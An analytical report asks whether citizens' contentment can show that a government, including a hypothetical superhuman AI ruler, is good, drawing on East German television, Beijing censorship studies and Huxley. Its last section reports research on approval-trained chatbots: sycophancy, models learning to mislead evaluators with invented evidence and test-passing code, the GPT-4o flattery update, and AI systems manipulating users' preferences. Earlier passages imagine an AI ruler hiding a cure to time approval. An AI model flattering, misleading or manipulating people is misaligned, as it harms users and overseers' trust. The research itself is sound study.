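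Zhou (2024), in *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments?*, used vignettes to examine why people in authoritarian countries rate their governments more highly than people in democracies do. Other researchers had suggested that respondents lie out of fear, that censorship and propaganda shape their opinions, or that their governments simply do a better job. Zhou surveyed people in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States and found that those under authoritarian rule tended to apply lower standards when rating their trust in their government and its responsiveness.

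Zhou then compared Beijing with Taipei, whose people share a language and much of their culture but live under different political systems, and also examined Taiwan's economic history. Zhou concluded that the low standards probably came from fast economic growth rather than from authoritarian rule. Comparing only two cities makes it hard to rule out other differences between them, but if Zhou is right, fast growth helps a government both by improving people's lives and by making them easier to please.

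Prati and Senik's finding seems to point the other way, since Americans became stricter as they grew richer. The two findings can be reconciled, because the Americans were rating their own lives over half a century and Zhou's respondents were rating their governments. People living through a boom may judge the government against the poverty they remember, while their children, who remember none, may expect much more. If so, citizens might judge a superhuman government that brought very rapid growth leniently for its first decades and strictly afterwards, whatever the quality of its decisions.

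### Wanting less

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes concludes that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) as a model for people whose desires shrink, without their noticing, to fit what they can get. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Elster distinguished it from a decision to want less, such as a Stoic might make after careful thought.

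Sen applied the idea to poverty, arguing that people who have been deprived all their lives often cannot bear to keep hoping for more, and learn to take pleasure in small things. Their happiness then makes their deprivation look milder than it is. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in a village in southern India that had no reliable supply of clean water. They had not considered their situation unjust, or protested, until a government programme taught them about it.

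The women in Nussbaum's village are a harder case for the own-experience test than the Americans who rated their lives on the ladder. The Americans could at least say that life had been worse five years earlier, but the village women had no better past to remember and nobody nearby who lived differently. By this test, the government that left them without clean water would have done better if it had never sent anyone to tell them what they lacked.

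Critics answer that it is insulting to tell contented people that their contentment doesn't count. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that people often have good reason to act on adaptive preferences. Everybody's desires adjust to their circumstances to some degree, and a person who would endorse a preference after thinking about it has reason to pursue it, however it arose. Elizabeth Barnes made a related point about disabled people, who often say that their lives are good. She argued that others can dismiss this as adaptation only if they already assume that disability is bad.

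In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader accepted that some preferences reflect deprivation but objected to treating the people who have them as unable to think for themselves. Many are making the best of bad options. A woman who lets her husband eat first may value her own health but know that she would be destitute if he left. Khader wanted outsiders to discuss such choices with the people concerned instead of overruling them.

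These objections work well against using the idea of adaptive preferences to take decisions away from people. They are less effective at defending contentment as proof of good government. One can respect the village women's judgment, leave every decision to them, and still doubt that their silence showed the water was acceptable. A fair test is to offer them clean water and see whether, after a year of using it, anyone wants the old supply back. This is close to Dewey's idea that people should judge a policy after living with it and learning the facts.

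The idea would be more dangerous if a superhuman government used it. The government could tell farmers who liked their way of life that they only liked it because they had never known anything better, and then move them to a city. The claim might be true, but humans could hardly check it, because the AI would know far more than they did about how they would feel in the city. One safeguard is to let doubts about adaptation count against reports of contentment but never against complaints. Someone who has got used to a bad situation and still complains about it probably has good reason.

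### Improvements that people stop noticing

Adaptation can also make good governments look worse than they are. People who grew up with clean water and vaccines rarely count them among the reasons their lives go well. If Prati and Senik are even half right, Americans' lives improved a great deal over fifty years while their survey answers barely changed. An opponent could have cited those answers as proof that governments had achieved nothing in that time.

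A ruler that depended on approval would therefore have a reason to time its improvements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can make four improvements in a four-year term, with an election at the end. Each improvement raises satisfaction by one point when it arrives, and half of the remaining effect wears off each year.

| When the ruler makes the improvements | Extra satisfaction at the election | Total years for which people enjoy the improvements |
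|---|---|---|
| All in the first year | 0.5 points | 16 |
| One each year | 1.9 points | 10 |
| All in the fourth year | 4 points | 4 |

The schedule that serves people best wins the least approval. A ruler that wanted to stay in office would hold back every benefit until the fourth year. It would also do anything harmful in the first year, since a loss of four points would have shrunk to half a point by the election. Human politicians already have this incentive, and Ward's finding that European voters react mostly to the final year suggests that acting on it may work. But politicians often cannot finish a hospital on schedule, and they have even less control over when a cure is found. A superhuman government might be able to choose the month in which it released a cure, without anyone else knowing that the cure had been ready for three years.

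People do not adapt to everything, as unemployment and disability show, so the ruler's incentive to postpone benefits would vary from one policy to another. It would gain most from postponing pleasant things that people quickly take for granted, and little from postponing a policy that ended long-term unemployment, because that benefit would not wear off.

### Who would write the vignettes

Vignettes could partly correct for changes in how people rate their lives. If citizens of a superhuman government rated both their own lives and a fixed set of invented lives, researchers could tell whether a steady average of 7 meant that life was the same or that people had become stricter. A set written before the AI took power would be especially useful, because the AI could not have designed it. Researchers could show people the same descriptions decades later and see where they placed their own lives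 among them.

The method would work best on changes in how people use the scale. It would also reveal some shrunken expectations, since a woman who thinks it normal to drink dirty water will probably rate a fictional neighbour with dirty water as fairly well off. It would work less well when people's feelings have adapted. A happy paralysed man might still imagine that a paralysed stranger must be miserable. He would then rate himself well above the stranger because he would be judging the same situation by two different standards.

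Whoever wrote the vignettes could strongly influence the result. If a government described five lives that were all worse than the typical citizen's, nearly everyone would rank near the top. King and colleagues note that researchers can make their assumptions more plausible by writing the stories carefully, but that this control "does not guarantee its proper use". A superhuman government could predict better than any human researcher how each wording would affect the answers, so its own vignettes would be of little use. Independent researchers, perhaps from several countries, would have to write the vignettes, test them and keep them out of the government's reach.

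Even honestly written vignettes can describe only lives that people can imagine. In 1959 nobody could have written one about a person with a smartphone or a drug that controls HIV. Vignettes therefore compare citizens' lives only with lives that somebody thought to describe, and can't show how far those lives fall short of what the ruler could have provided.

Researchers make the correction when they analyze the answers, which does not by itself change what citizens believe when they vote. The Chinese respondents who placed themselves below Moses had still said that they had some influence, and if they had been able to vote, they would have voted with that impression. For vignettes to help hold a ruler to account, citizens would have to hear the corrected results and trust them over their own sense of how things were going. They would then be relying on statisticians, although the main attraction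 of the own-experience test was that citizens could judge a government without experts.

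## East German television viewers and contentment produced by governments

People's feelings and standards can change after a disability or a long economic boom, which makes their reported satisfaction hard to interpret. Nobody plans those changes, but a government that fears unrest has a reason to cause similar ones on purpose. Dictatorships have long tried to produce contentment with propaganda, censorship and entertainment, but researchers seldom find out how well this works because such governments rarely allow honest surveys. East Germany in the 1980s is an exception, although the television that made its people more content came from West Germany.

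### Television in the Dresden district

Most East Germans could watch the two main West German public channels. According to *Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany* (Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka, 2026), people in 25 of the 215 counties could not, because they lived too far from the transmitters or behind hills. Most of these counties were around Dresden in the south-east or on the northern coast, and other East Germans called the area the "valley of the clueless".

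Many scholars believed that Western broadcasts had weakened communist governments by showing people how much better others lived. If so, people around Dresden should have supported the government more than other East Germans did. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested this with surveys by the Central Institute for Youth Research, which advised the East German authorities and had to keep its results secret.

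Between November 1988 and February 1989, the institute questioned 3,564 people in eight districts, most of them teenagers and young adults. It handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups, such as lecture classes, and collected the answers in a sealed urn. Some people may still have hidden their opinions, but that would distort the comparison only if people around Dresden hid theirs more or less than others did.

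Respondents said on a four-point scale how far they believed in the Marxist-Leninist worldview, felt closely attached to East Germany, and thought that those in power acted in line with their own views. About 78% largely or fully agreed that they felt closely attached to the country.

People who disliked the government may have been keener to watch western television, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would prove little. Kern and Hainmueller instead relied on the fact that whether people watched depended largely on where they lived. In the Dresden district 64% never watched it, compared with 2% elsewhere. East Germans also had little chance to move for better reception, since on average they moved to another county about once in 64 years.

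The instrumental variables method compares people by where they lived instead of by whether they watched, then scales up the difference. For example, suppose support for the government is 0.14 points higher outside the Dresden district, and the share of people who watch West German television is 66 percentage points higher. If television is the only reason for the difference in support, its effect on the people who watched because of where they lived is 0.14 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.21 points.

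Kern and Hainmueller found that western television made people more supportive of the East German government. After they adjusted for age, sex and family background, the effect on each of the three answers was 0.19 to 0.26 points, or roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. They describe viewers as more satisfied with life in East Germany, but they report results only for support for the government and satisfaction with leisure, not life satisfaction as a whole.

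The method would fail if people around Dresden disliked the government for some other reason. Kern and Hainmueller found that the district was much like the others in housing, health care and pollution, and had voted much like them in 1946, in the last reasonably free elections. They also repeated the analysis with an earlier survey, from 1984, that included 167 people from Greifswald, a northern town that also mostly lacked western television. Using Greifswald in place of Dresden gave a similar result, which is the best reason to think that television was the cause and not something peculiar to Dresden.

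### Exit visas and satellite dishes

There is only weak evidence that viewers supported their government because western programmes showed them crime and unemployment in the West. They felt slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference may have been chance. The effect on leisure was much clearer. Western television raised people's satisfaction with their leisure options by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas and clubs, and people watched television mainly for entertainment. Kern and Hainmueller conclude that western films and shows made life under communism easier to bear.

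Applications to leave the country support the same conclusion. Applicants risked losing their jobs or being prosecuted, so few would have applied without meaning it. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average of the eight districts. Counties in the district without western television had an average of 6.0 applications per 1,000 residents a year between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception. Television was not the only influence, though, since East Berlin had good reception and still had 11.8 applications per 1,000.

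The government took a long time to see western television as useful. After it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, party youth squads tore down hundreds of rooftop aerials pointing west. From 1973 it tolerated viewing. In the 1980s people in areas with poor reception put up illegal satellite dishes, and local officials in the town of Weissenberg begged the authorities to let theirs stay. They wrote that residents had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. These officials had a reason to exaggerate, but in August 1988 the party leadership lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes. It apparently also considered building relay stations to bring western television to Dresden.

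East Germany did not make the programmes, and for most of this period it benefited from contentment that it had tried to prevent. The contentment was real, since an enjoyable evening makes life better. Viewers became more favourable to their own government because of programmes that West German broadcasters had provided, so if they made a mistake, it was about where the improvement came from.

The effect was also modest. In the invented example earlier in this report, a shift of this size would raise the share of people content under a bad government from 30% to about 40%. A contented citizen could then be 69% sure that the government was good, instead of 75%.

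### The collapse of 1989

The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, nine months after the survey ended. In the free election of March 1990, 75% of voters chose parties that wanted to unite with West Germany, and the successor to the ruling party won 16.4%, according to *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (Stegmann, 2018). Some respondents had probably lied. Others may have felt attached to the country without wanting to keep its government, or may have made the best of a life they saw no way to change. They got a way out when Hungary began opening its border with Austria in May 1989, and thousands of East Germans left through it that summer.

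Western television did not measurably prevent protest in East Germany, whatever its effect on the government's popularity, and it does not seem to have spread protest either. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution* (2011) describes a study in which Kern matched counties with and without western television and found no significant difference in how protests spread. He and two colleagues later examined 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990. They report in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests* (2015) that, after accounting for other differences, counties without western television were no more or less likely to have protests.

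*Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990* (Grdešić 2014) followed events over time instead and found that western coverage of protests was associated with more protest in the first phase of the revolution. Both findings could be right if news of the protests quickly reached people without western television through friends and relatives. But growing protests would also have attracted more coverage, so the link over time is weaker evidence that television had an effect.

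Western news made people distrust East German news. In *Sometimes Less Is More* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2019), the political scientists Christian Gläßel and Katrin Paula compared 17,551 ratings of state media from weekly surveys with each day's West German news reports. People who could receive western television strongly disapproved when state news left out or falsified events. A government can therefore lose support by lying to people who can check.

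Visitors from the West had a clearer effect on politics than television did. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make visits by West Germans easier, with especially simple rules for districts near the border. Stegmann compared districts just inside this zone with districts just outside it, all of which had western television. Districts inside the zone had 13.5% more visitors, 25% more days of protest in 1989, and a 9.6% lower vote share for the successor to the ruling party. Visitors may have been more persuasive because they were often relatives, and learning what a cousin earns in a similar job gives a better comparison than a television drama does.

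### Uncensored internet for students in Beijing

East Germans broke the law to watch western television, but students in Beijing had little interest in foreign news when researchers offered it to them for free. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave randomly chosen students 18 months of free access to tools that bypass China's internet censorship. The sample was 1,800 students according to their 2018 draft, and about 1,400 according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

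Nearly half the students who received only the tools never used them, and fewer than 5% used them to read foreign news. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang explains that these students grew up with a blocked internet, and that many Chinese people feel the blocked internet suits their needs well enough.

Another group also received newsletters about foreign websites and small cash prizes for answering questions about the news. After four months of this, the students kept reading, spending an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*, up from almost none. Nearly a quarter of the students who had newly discovered foreign news paid for access when the experiment ended. This suggests that they had ignored the news because they underestimated its value, not because they feared the authorities.

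Reading the news lowered the students' opinion of the government. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated its economic performance 1.25 points lower and its political performance 1.31 points lower than other students did. Their trust in it was 21.3% lower, and they were 64% more likely to plan to study abroad. Their roommates learned some of the news from them, but too little spread this way to inform most students, even if many more people had free access.

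The students who read foreign news judged the government much more harshly than before, though they lived in the same dormitories and their own lives had barely changed. Their new judgment was not necessarily more accurate, since foreign newspapers mostly report bad news, and Americans, who have a free press, rate their country far worse than their own lives. But the students' earlier approval had clearly depended on what they did not know, and censorship had worked partly by leaving them with no wish to find out.

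### The pastry cook, soma and the experience machine

Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue about rhetoric from the fourth century BC, describes a public that prefers whoever pleases it. Socrates compares crowd-pleasing politicians to pastry cooks, who know what people enjoy but not what keeps them healthy. He says that if the Athenians put him on trial, he would be like a doctor prosecuted by a pastry cook before a jury of children. The cook would remind the children that the doctor had cut them, starved them and given them bitter medicine, while the cook had given them sweets. The doctor could only answer that he had done it for their health, and the children would shout him down.

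The children are right about how they feel and who made them feel that way, but they judge before the results are in, much as the Harvard physics students undervalued the class that taught them more. Socrates expects adults to make a similar mistake over a longer period. He says Athens's celebrated leaders filled the city with harbours, walls and tribute but did not make it just, and that when the damage shows, people will blame whoever is advising them at the time.

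A defender of the own-experience test can reply that citizens are not children. Adults agree to painful operations, and a child who recovers may later thank the doctor. This reply works when people see the results in time to connect them with the treatment, but not if the cook can keep people feeling well while they get sicker.

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the rulers of a world state keep their citizens content. They grow people in bottles, train them from infancy to like the work of their caste, and give them soma, a drug that removes unhappiness without a hangover. One ruler, Mustapha Mond, says that people get what they want and never want what they can't get. He also cites an experiment in which the rulers settled 22,000 members of the highest caste on Cyprus to govern themselves. After a civil war killed 19,000 of them, the survivors asked the rulers to take over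 again.

In Huxley's *Brave New World*, Mond's subjects would say they were content in any survey about their lives, and most of them would be telling the truth about how they felt. John, who grew up outside this society, rejects it and claims the right to be unhappy. Huxley gives Mond a good reply, which is that this right includes disease, hunger and fear.

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the objection with a thought experiment, published in 1974 and again in 1989. He imagined an experience machine that could give a person any experience they liked, such as writing a great poem or being loved. In the 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, people enter for life and forget that they have done so. Trustworthy beings run the machines, and everyone else may use one too, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. Most people say they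 would refuse, with 84% doing so in a study by the philosopher Dan Weijers and 71% in one by Hindriks and Douven. Nozick and many others concluded that how well a life goes depends on more than how it feels.

In Weijers's study, about a third of those who refused had rejected some part of Nozick's story, for example because they worried that the machine might break down. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that others wanted to keep the life they had, and he reversed the story to test this. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, says that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. If people valued reality for its own sake, most should have said yes, but roughly half of De Brigard's respondents chose to stay. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends the view that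 such biases help to explain why people usually refuse the machine.

In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers also calls preference for the status quo the best explanation, but his later results suggest it is only a partial one. When he asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine, the share in favour of the machine rose by 40 percentage points, to just over half. Only about 12 points came from removing the effect of the status quo. The rest came from choosing for somebody else and from a story with fewer distractions.

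These experiments weaken Nozick's case that reality matters in itself, but they do not support judging a government by its citizens' contentment. If people tend to keep whatever life they are used to, citizens living in a comfortable illusion will vote to keep it and those outside will vote to stay out, so neither vote would show which life was better.

### Pleasure, desire and objective goods

Whether people can tell how well their own lives go depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists believe only pleasure and pain matter. On their view, soma and western television improve people's lives, and people are well placed to notice. Engineered contentment is then a problem only when a ruler changes how people rate their lives without changing how they feel, for example by lowering their standards. A hedonist could still object to Mond's government if it shortened people's lives or could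 have made them happier.

On desire-based views, life goes well when people get what they actually want. A woman who wants a faithful husband is worse off if he deceives her, even if she never finds out. A ruler who makes people believe falsely that their wishes have come true has therefore done nothing for them, and they can't discover this from their own experience. Huxley's rulers avoid the problem by changing the wishes. Some philosophers respond by counting only the desires people would have if they were well informed. This matters because, in the Beijing experiment, a few months of reading changed what students wanted from their government and where they planned to live.

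Others think that things such as knowledge, friendship, health and freedom are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, Mond's subjects lack much of what makes life good, and their contentment is not evidence to the contrary. But somebody has to decide which things count, and a ruler that did so could overrule people's own view of their lives, just as it could by calling their preferences adaptive.

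Hedonism is the only view on which people's feelings are a nearly complete guide to how well their lives are going. Experience matters less on the other views, but pain, fear and hunger are bad on all of them, so complaints would still be good evidence of harm even when contentment was poor evidence of success.

### A ruler with no West Germany next door

East Germany could not choose what its people watched. It offered everyone the same state programmes, and when it tried to make them more entertaining in 1982, most viewers still preferred western ones. It also knew little about what pleased each person, because the party restricted the questions its own researchers could ask.

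A superhuman government could find out what lifts each citizen's mood, supply it, and learn from millions of attempts a day. AI models that people already use for company and advice can please users in ways that do not serve them. To raise the share of contented people from 30% to 85%, as the bad government did in the invented example, a ruler would need roughly five times the effect of western television in East Germany, measured in standard deviations. Nobody knows whether any ruler could achieve this, but nobody designed western television to make East Germans content, so its effect is a poor guide to how large an effect a government could produce.

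Gläßel and Paula found that East Germans turned against state news when they could see what it had left out. A superhuman government could avoid this by leaving out only what people had no way of checking. It might not need to block anything if it could keep citizens as uninterested in outside news as most of the Beijing students were.

Engineered contentment would be hardest to expose if the government ruled the whole world. East Germans had relatives in West Germany who could visit them, and in 1989 they could go there themselves. Under a single world government there would be no foreign broadcasts or visitors, and dissatisfied people could not leave.

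Citizens of a superhuman government with independent neighbours could check their own contentment with a version of the Beijing experiment. Researchers outside the government's control would pick people at random, pay them to follow foreign news for several months, and compare their opinion of the government with everyone else's. If the informed group were much less satisfied, the public's contentment would have depended partly on ignorance. The experiment could not detect a ruler that had shaped people's desires from childhood, because those people might read foreign news and see nothing in it that they wanted.

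## Chatbots trained on users' approval

AI companies collect people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, then adjust the chatbot to give more of the answers people like. No government has yet learned what pleases each citizen and supplied it, but the own-experience test would put a government under much the same pressure to please.

Chatbots trained on users' approval are the closest existing case of an AI judged by the experience of the people it serves. Their best-known fault is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users. Many users like being flattered, and researchers can compare what users like with what happens to them.

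### How ratings shape a chatbot

A company starts with a model that has learned to predict text from a huge amount of writing, and trains it further on examples of good answers. The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps:

1. People see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives every answer a score.
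3. The chatbot writes new answers, and the reward model scores them.
4. The company adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then goes back to step 3.

Training on users' approval does not take into account why people preferred an answer, so it produces more of whatever quality they chose the answer for, whether that was being correct or agreeing with them.

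Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the usual model of step 2, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

In an idealised version of step 4, the new chance of each answer is proportional to

old chance × e^(*β* × score)

where *β* measures how strongly the company trains for high scores.

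In an example with invented numbers, a user states a false belief. Before training, the chatbot agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user the other 70%. People prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, so it scores about 0.41 higher. Each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

| Strength of training (*β*) | Chance that the chatbot agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
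| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

Training has turned the raters' slight preference for agreement into a nearly constant habit in the chatbot. If they had preferred the correction by 60 to 40 instead, the strongest training would have cut agreement to less than 1%. Adding more raters would not help, because they would share the preference, just as voters share the luck of a commodity boom.

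Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often score agreement above correction, and that training then made models more sycophantic. They also show mathematically that the shift is small when a model almost never agreed with a user's error before training. Sycophancy should therefore be worst on questions where the model could easily either agree with the user or correct them, which probably include many questions about people's private lives.

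### Warnings from 2019 and 2024

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped to develop training on human preferences, warned in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning would be better at serving goals people can measure than goals they can't. One of his examples was raising people's reported life satisfaction, which is much easier to measure than whether they live good lives. He also argued that trial and error could teach an AI how to win someone's vote for a candidate, but not whether electing that candidate would bring about the society the voter wants.

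In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes errors harder to spot. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more money for judging correctly.

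After training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the reading version with the 9.4-point rise, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025).

People also accepted more of the wrong answers. The share rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% in the two reading tests, and from 30% to 48% in programming. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people tended to run. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less.

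These were quick judgments of small models on two tasks, and experience might have exposed some of the errors later. Someone who used a faulty program every day for a year would probably notice the fault, but a wrong answer about a long document might never cause the reader any trouble.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press to rate answers. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of users. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

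Before launching the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this "the wrong call".

The launch finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after watching early use and feedback, OpenAI had concluded something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

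Users had also complained. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person objected that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, thanked everyone who had spoken up and said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback.

The trial hid the problem because it measured users' average approval, but users' complaints exposed it. Those who complained had advantages over people in a trial because they knew the earlier version well and could discover online that the model was praising everybody else too. The flattery was also crude enough to notice, so a subtler update might have passed the trial and drawn no complaints.

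OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but it warns that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This fits the view that experience is better evidence of bad service than of good service. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, was more sceptical. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes him as saying that using thumbs-up data at all is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

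### Who was right in a quarrel

OpenAI withdrew an unusually flattering model, but ordinary models flatter people too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). On general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 48% more often than human advisers did.

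The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that the poster behaved badly in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined they were in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

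People whose chatbot took their side in the real quarrel felt more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or put things right, by 0.49 points. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When people wrote to the other person, 75% of those the chatbot had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had supported.

Participants still preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. They often described it as objective or fair, although it mostly repeated their own view. The effect on their judgment was about the same whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI, and whether its tone was warm or neutral.

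The experiments had no neutral version of the chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore compare praise with criticism and can't show how much each moved people from the view they would have reached alone. The experiments measured what people intended to do after a short exchange, not what they went on to do. In the third experiment the chatbot had only one side of the story, so some of the people it made more confident may have been right.

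The more serious problem for the own-experience test is that bad advice about a quarrel may harm someone other than the user. A woman who decides not to apologise to her sister may feel better, but the sister can't rate the chatbot's advice. The user is also poorly placed to judge it, because she doesn't know what a more critical adviser would have told her. Like patients who rate agreeable doctors highly, she is judging the advice by how it felt rather than by its effects.

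### People who regretted it and people who did not

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Suppose someone asks whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude says yes without question, it may distort the person's beliefs. If it declares that protecting oneself matters more than talking things through, it may replace the person's values with its own. If it writes an angry message and the person sends it unchanged, they may have done something they would not otherwise have done.

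One version of Claude filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a more capable version graded the rest from no risk to severe risk. No researcher read the conversations. In a test, over 95% of Claude's grades were within one level of those given by human graders.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, Claude posed a severe risk to users' beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, to their values in one in 2,100, and to their actions in one in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70 for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those about software. The researchers estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would pose a severe risk to users' beliefs.

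Users had usually requested the kind of response they got, for example by asking "am I wrong?" or asking Claude to write a message for them, and they seldom argued with it. When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it mostly did so by endorsing what they already suspected.

Sharma and colleagues also examined another sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with at least a moderate risk of distorting beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, so a conversation with a thumbs-up was slightly more likely to be risky. Similarly, high student ratings of professors at the Air Force Academy were weak evidence that their students would do worse in later courses.

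Users gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs that they had acted against their own values, but still gave above-average ratings to those with signs that they had taken on false beliefs.

Two groups of about 50 cases each show why. In the first, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or helped to write. Many regretted it at once, and one complaint was "it wasn't me". In the second, people had come to believe, for example, that the police or intelligence services were watching them. Some lost money, ended relationships or got into legal trouble, but most kept their beliefs.

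Someone who sends a cruel message written by a chatbot may get an angry reply within minutes. They know the chatbot wrote it and can imagine what they would have written themselves, so they can trace the harm to the chatbot and compare it with a plausible alternative. A man who believes that his colleagues are spying on him also notices when they start to avoid him, but he takes this as proof that he was right, so his experience can't correct the belief.

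A government could do the same kind of damage if it misled people about why their lives had got worse. Judging a government by one's own experience works better when it makes people do things they regret than when it misleads them.

The contrast between regret and continued belief comes partly from the method. Researchers could often recognise a harmful action only because the user came back and said they regretted it, so we would expect those users to give low ratings. The figures leave out people who regretted a message but never told Claude, and people who have not yet realised they made a mistake. This objection applies less to the finding about beliefs, but the grading model had to judge from the conversation alone whether a belief was false, and the researchers admit that their summaries sometimes misdescribed the conversations.

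The study has other limits. It covers one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it doesn't show what happened to users later. It mostly measures the risk of harm, not harm itself. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and because they rate whole conversations, the researchers couldn't tell how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample over the year, but Sharma and colleagues can't say whether Claude, its users or the people who rate it had changed.

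They also tested whether Anthropic's own training would make the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers, had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each, and used a standard reward model to pick the best. Picking answers this way barely changed how common harmful ones were. That is better than the users' ratings would suggest, since Anthropic had also trained the reward model to favor honesty and harmlessness. But the reward model did little to discourage harmful answers.

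### Countermeasures and whether they work

OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode relied partly on users and partly on other checks. It promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if users liked the model in trials. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which seems better than relying on thumbs-up ratings.

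But an AI can also raise long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI shows him some anyway, he hates it, and the reward for that turn is −100. He then becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates every further item at +100. Over three turns or more, converting him yields the highest total reward.

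Carroll and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak conditions, rewarding an AI for people's satisfaction at each moment over a long enough period always gives it a reason to influence them. A short period can create different incentives to influence people. Judging by Bob's original wishes avoids converting him, but would lock those wishes in even if they were bad. Of the eight objectives the researchers compared, each either encouraged influence that people might not want or was so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many situations. They remain fairly hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a perfect theory of whose wishes count.

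In another of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries pleases her more than reminding her about vegetables, and she ends up perfectly happy with fast food. She would give the assistant full marks. Unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, she knows all the relevant facts about her life, but the assistant has changed what she wants from life.

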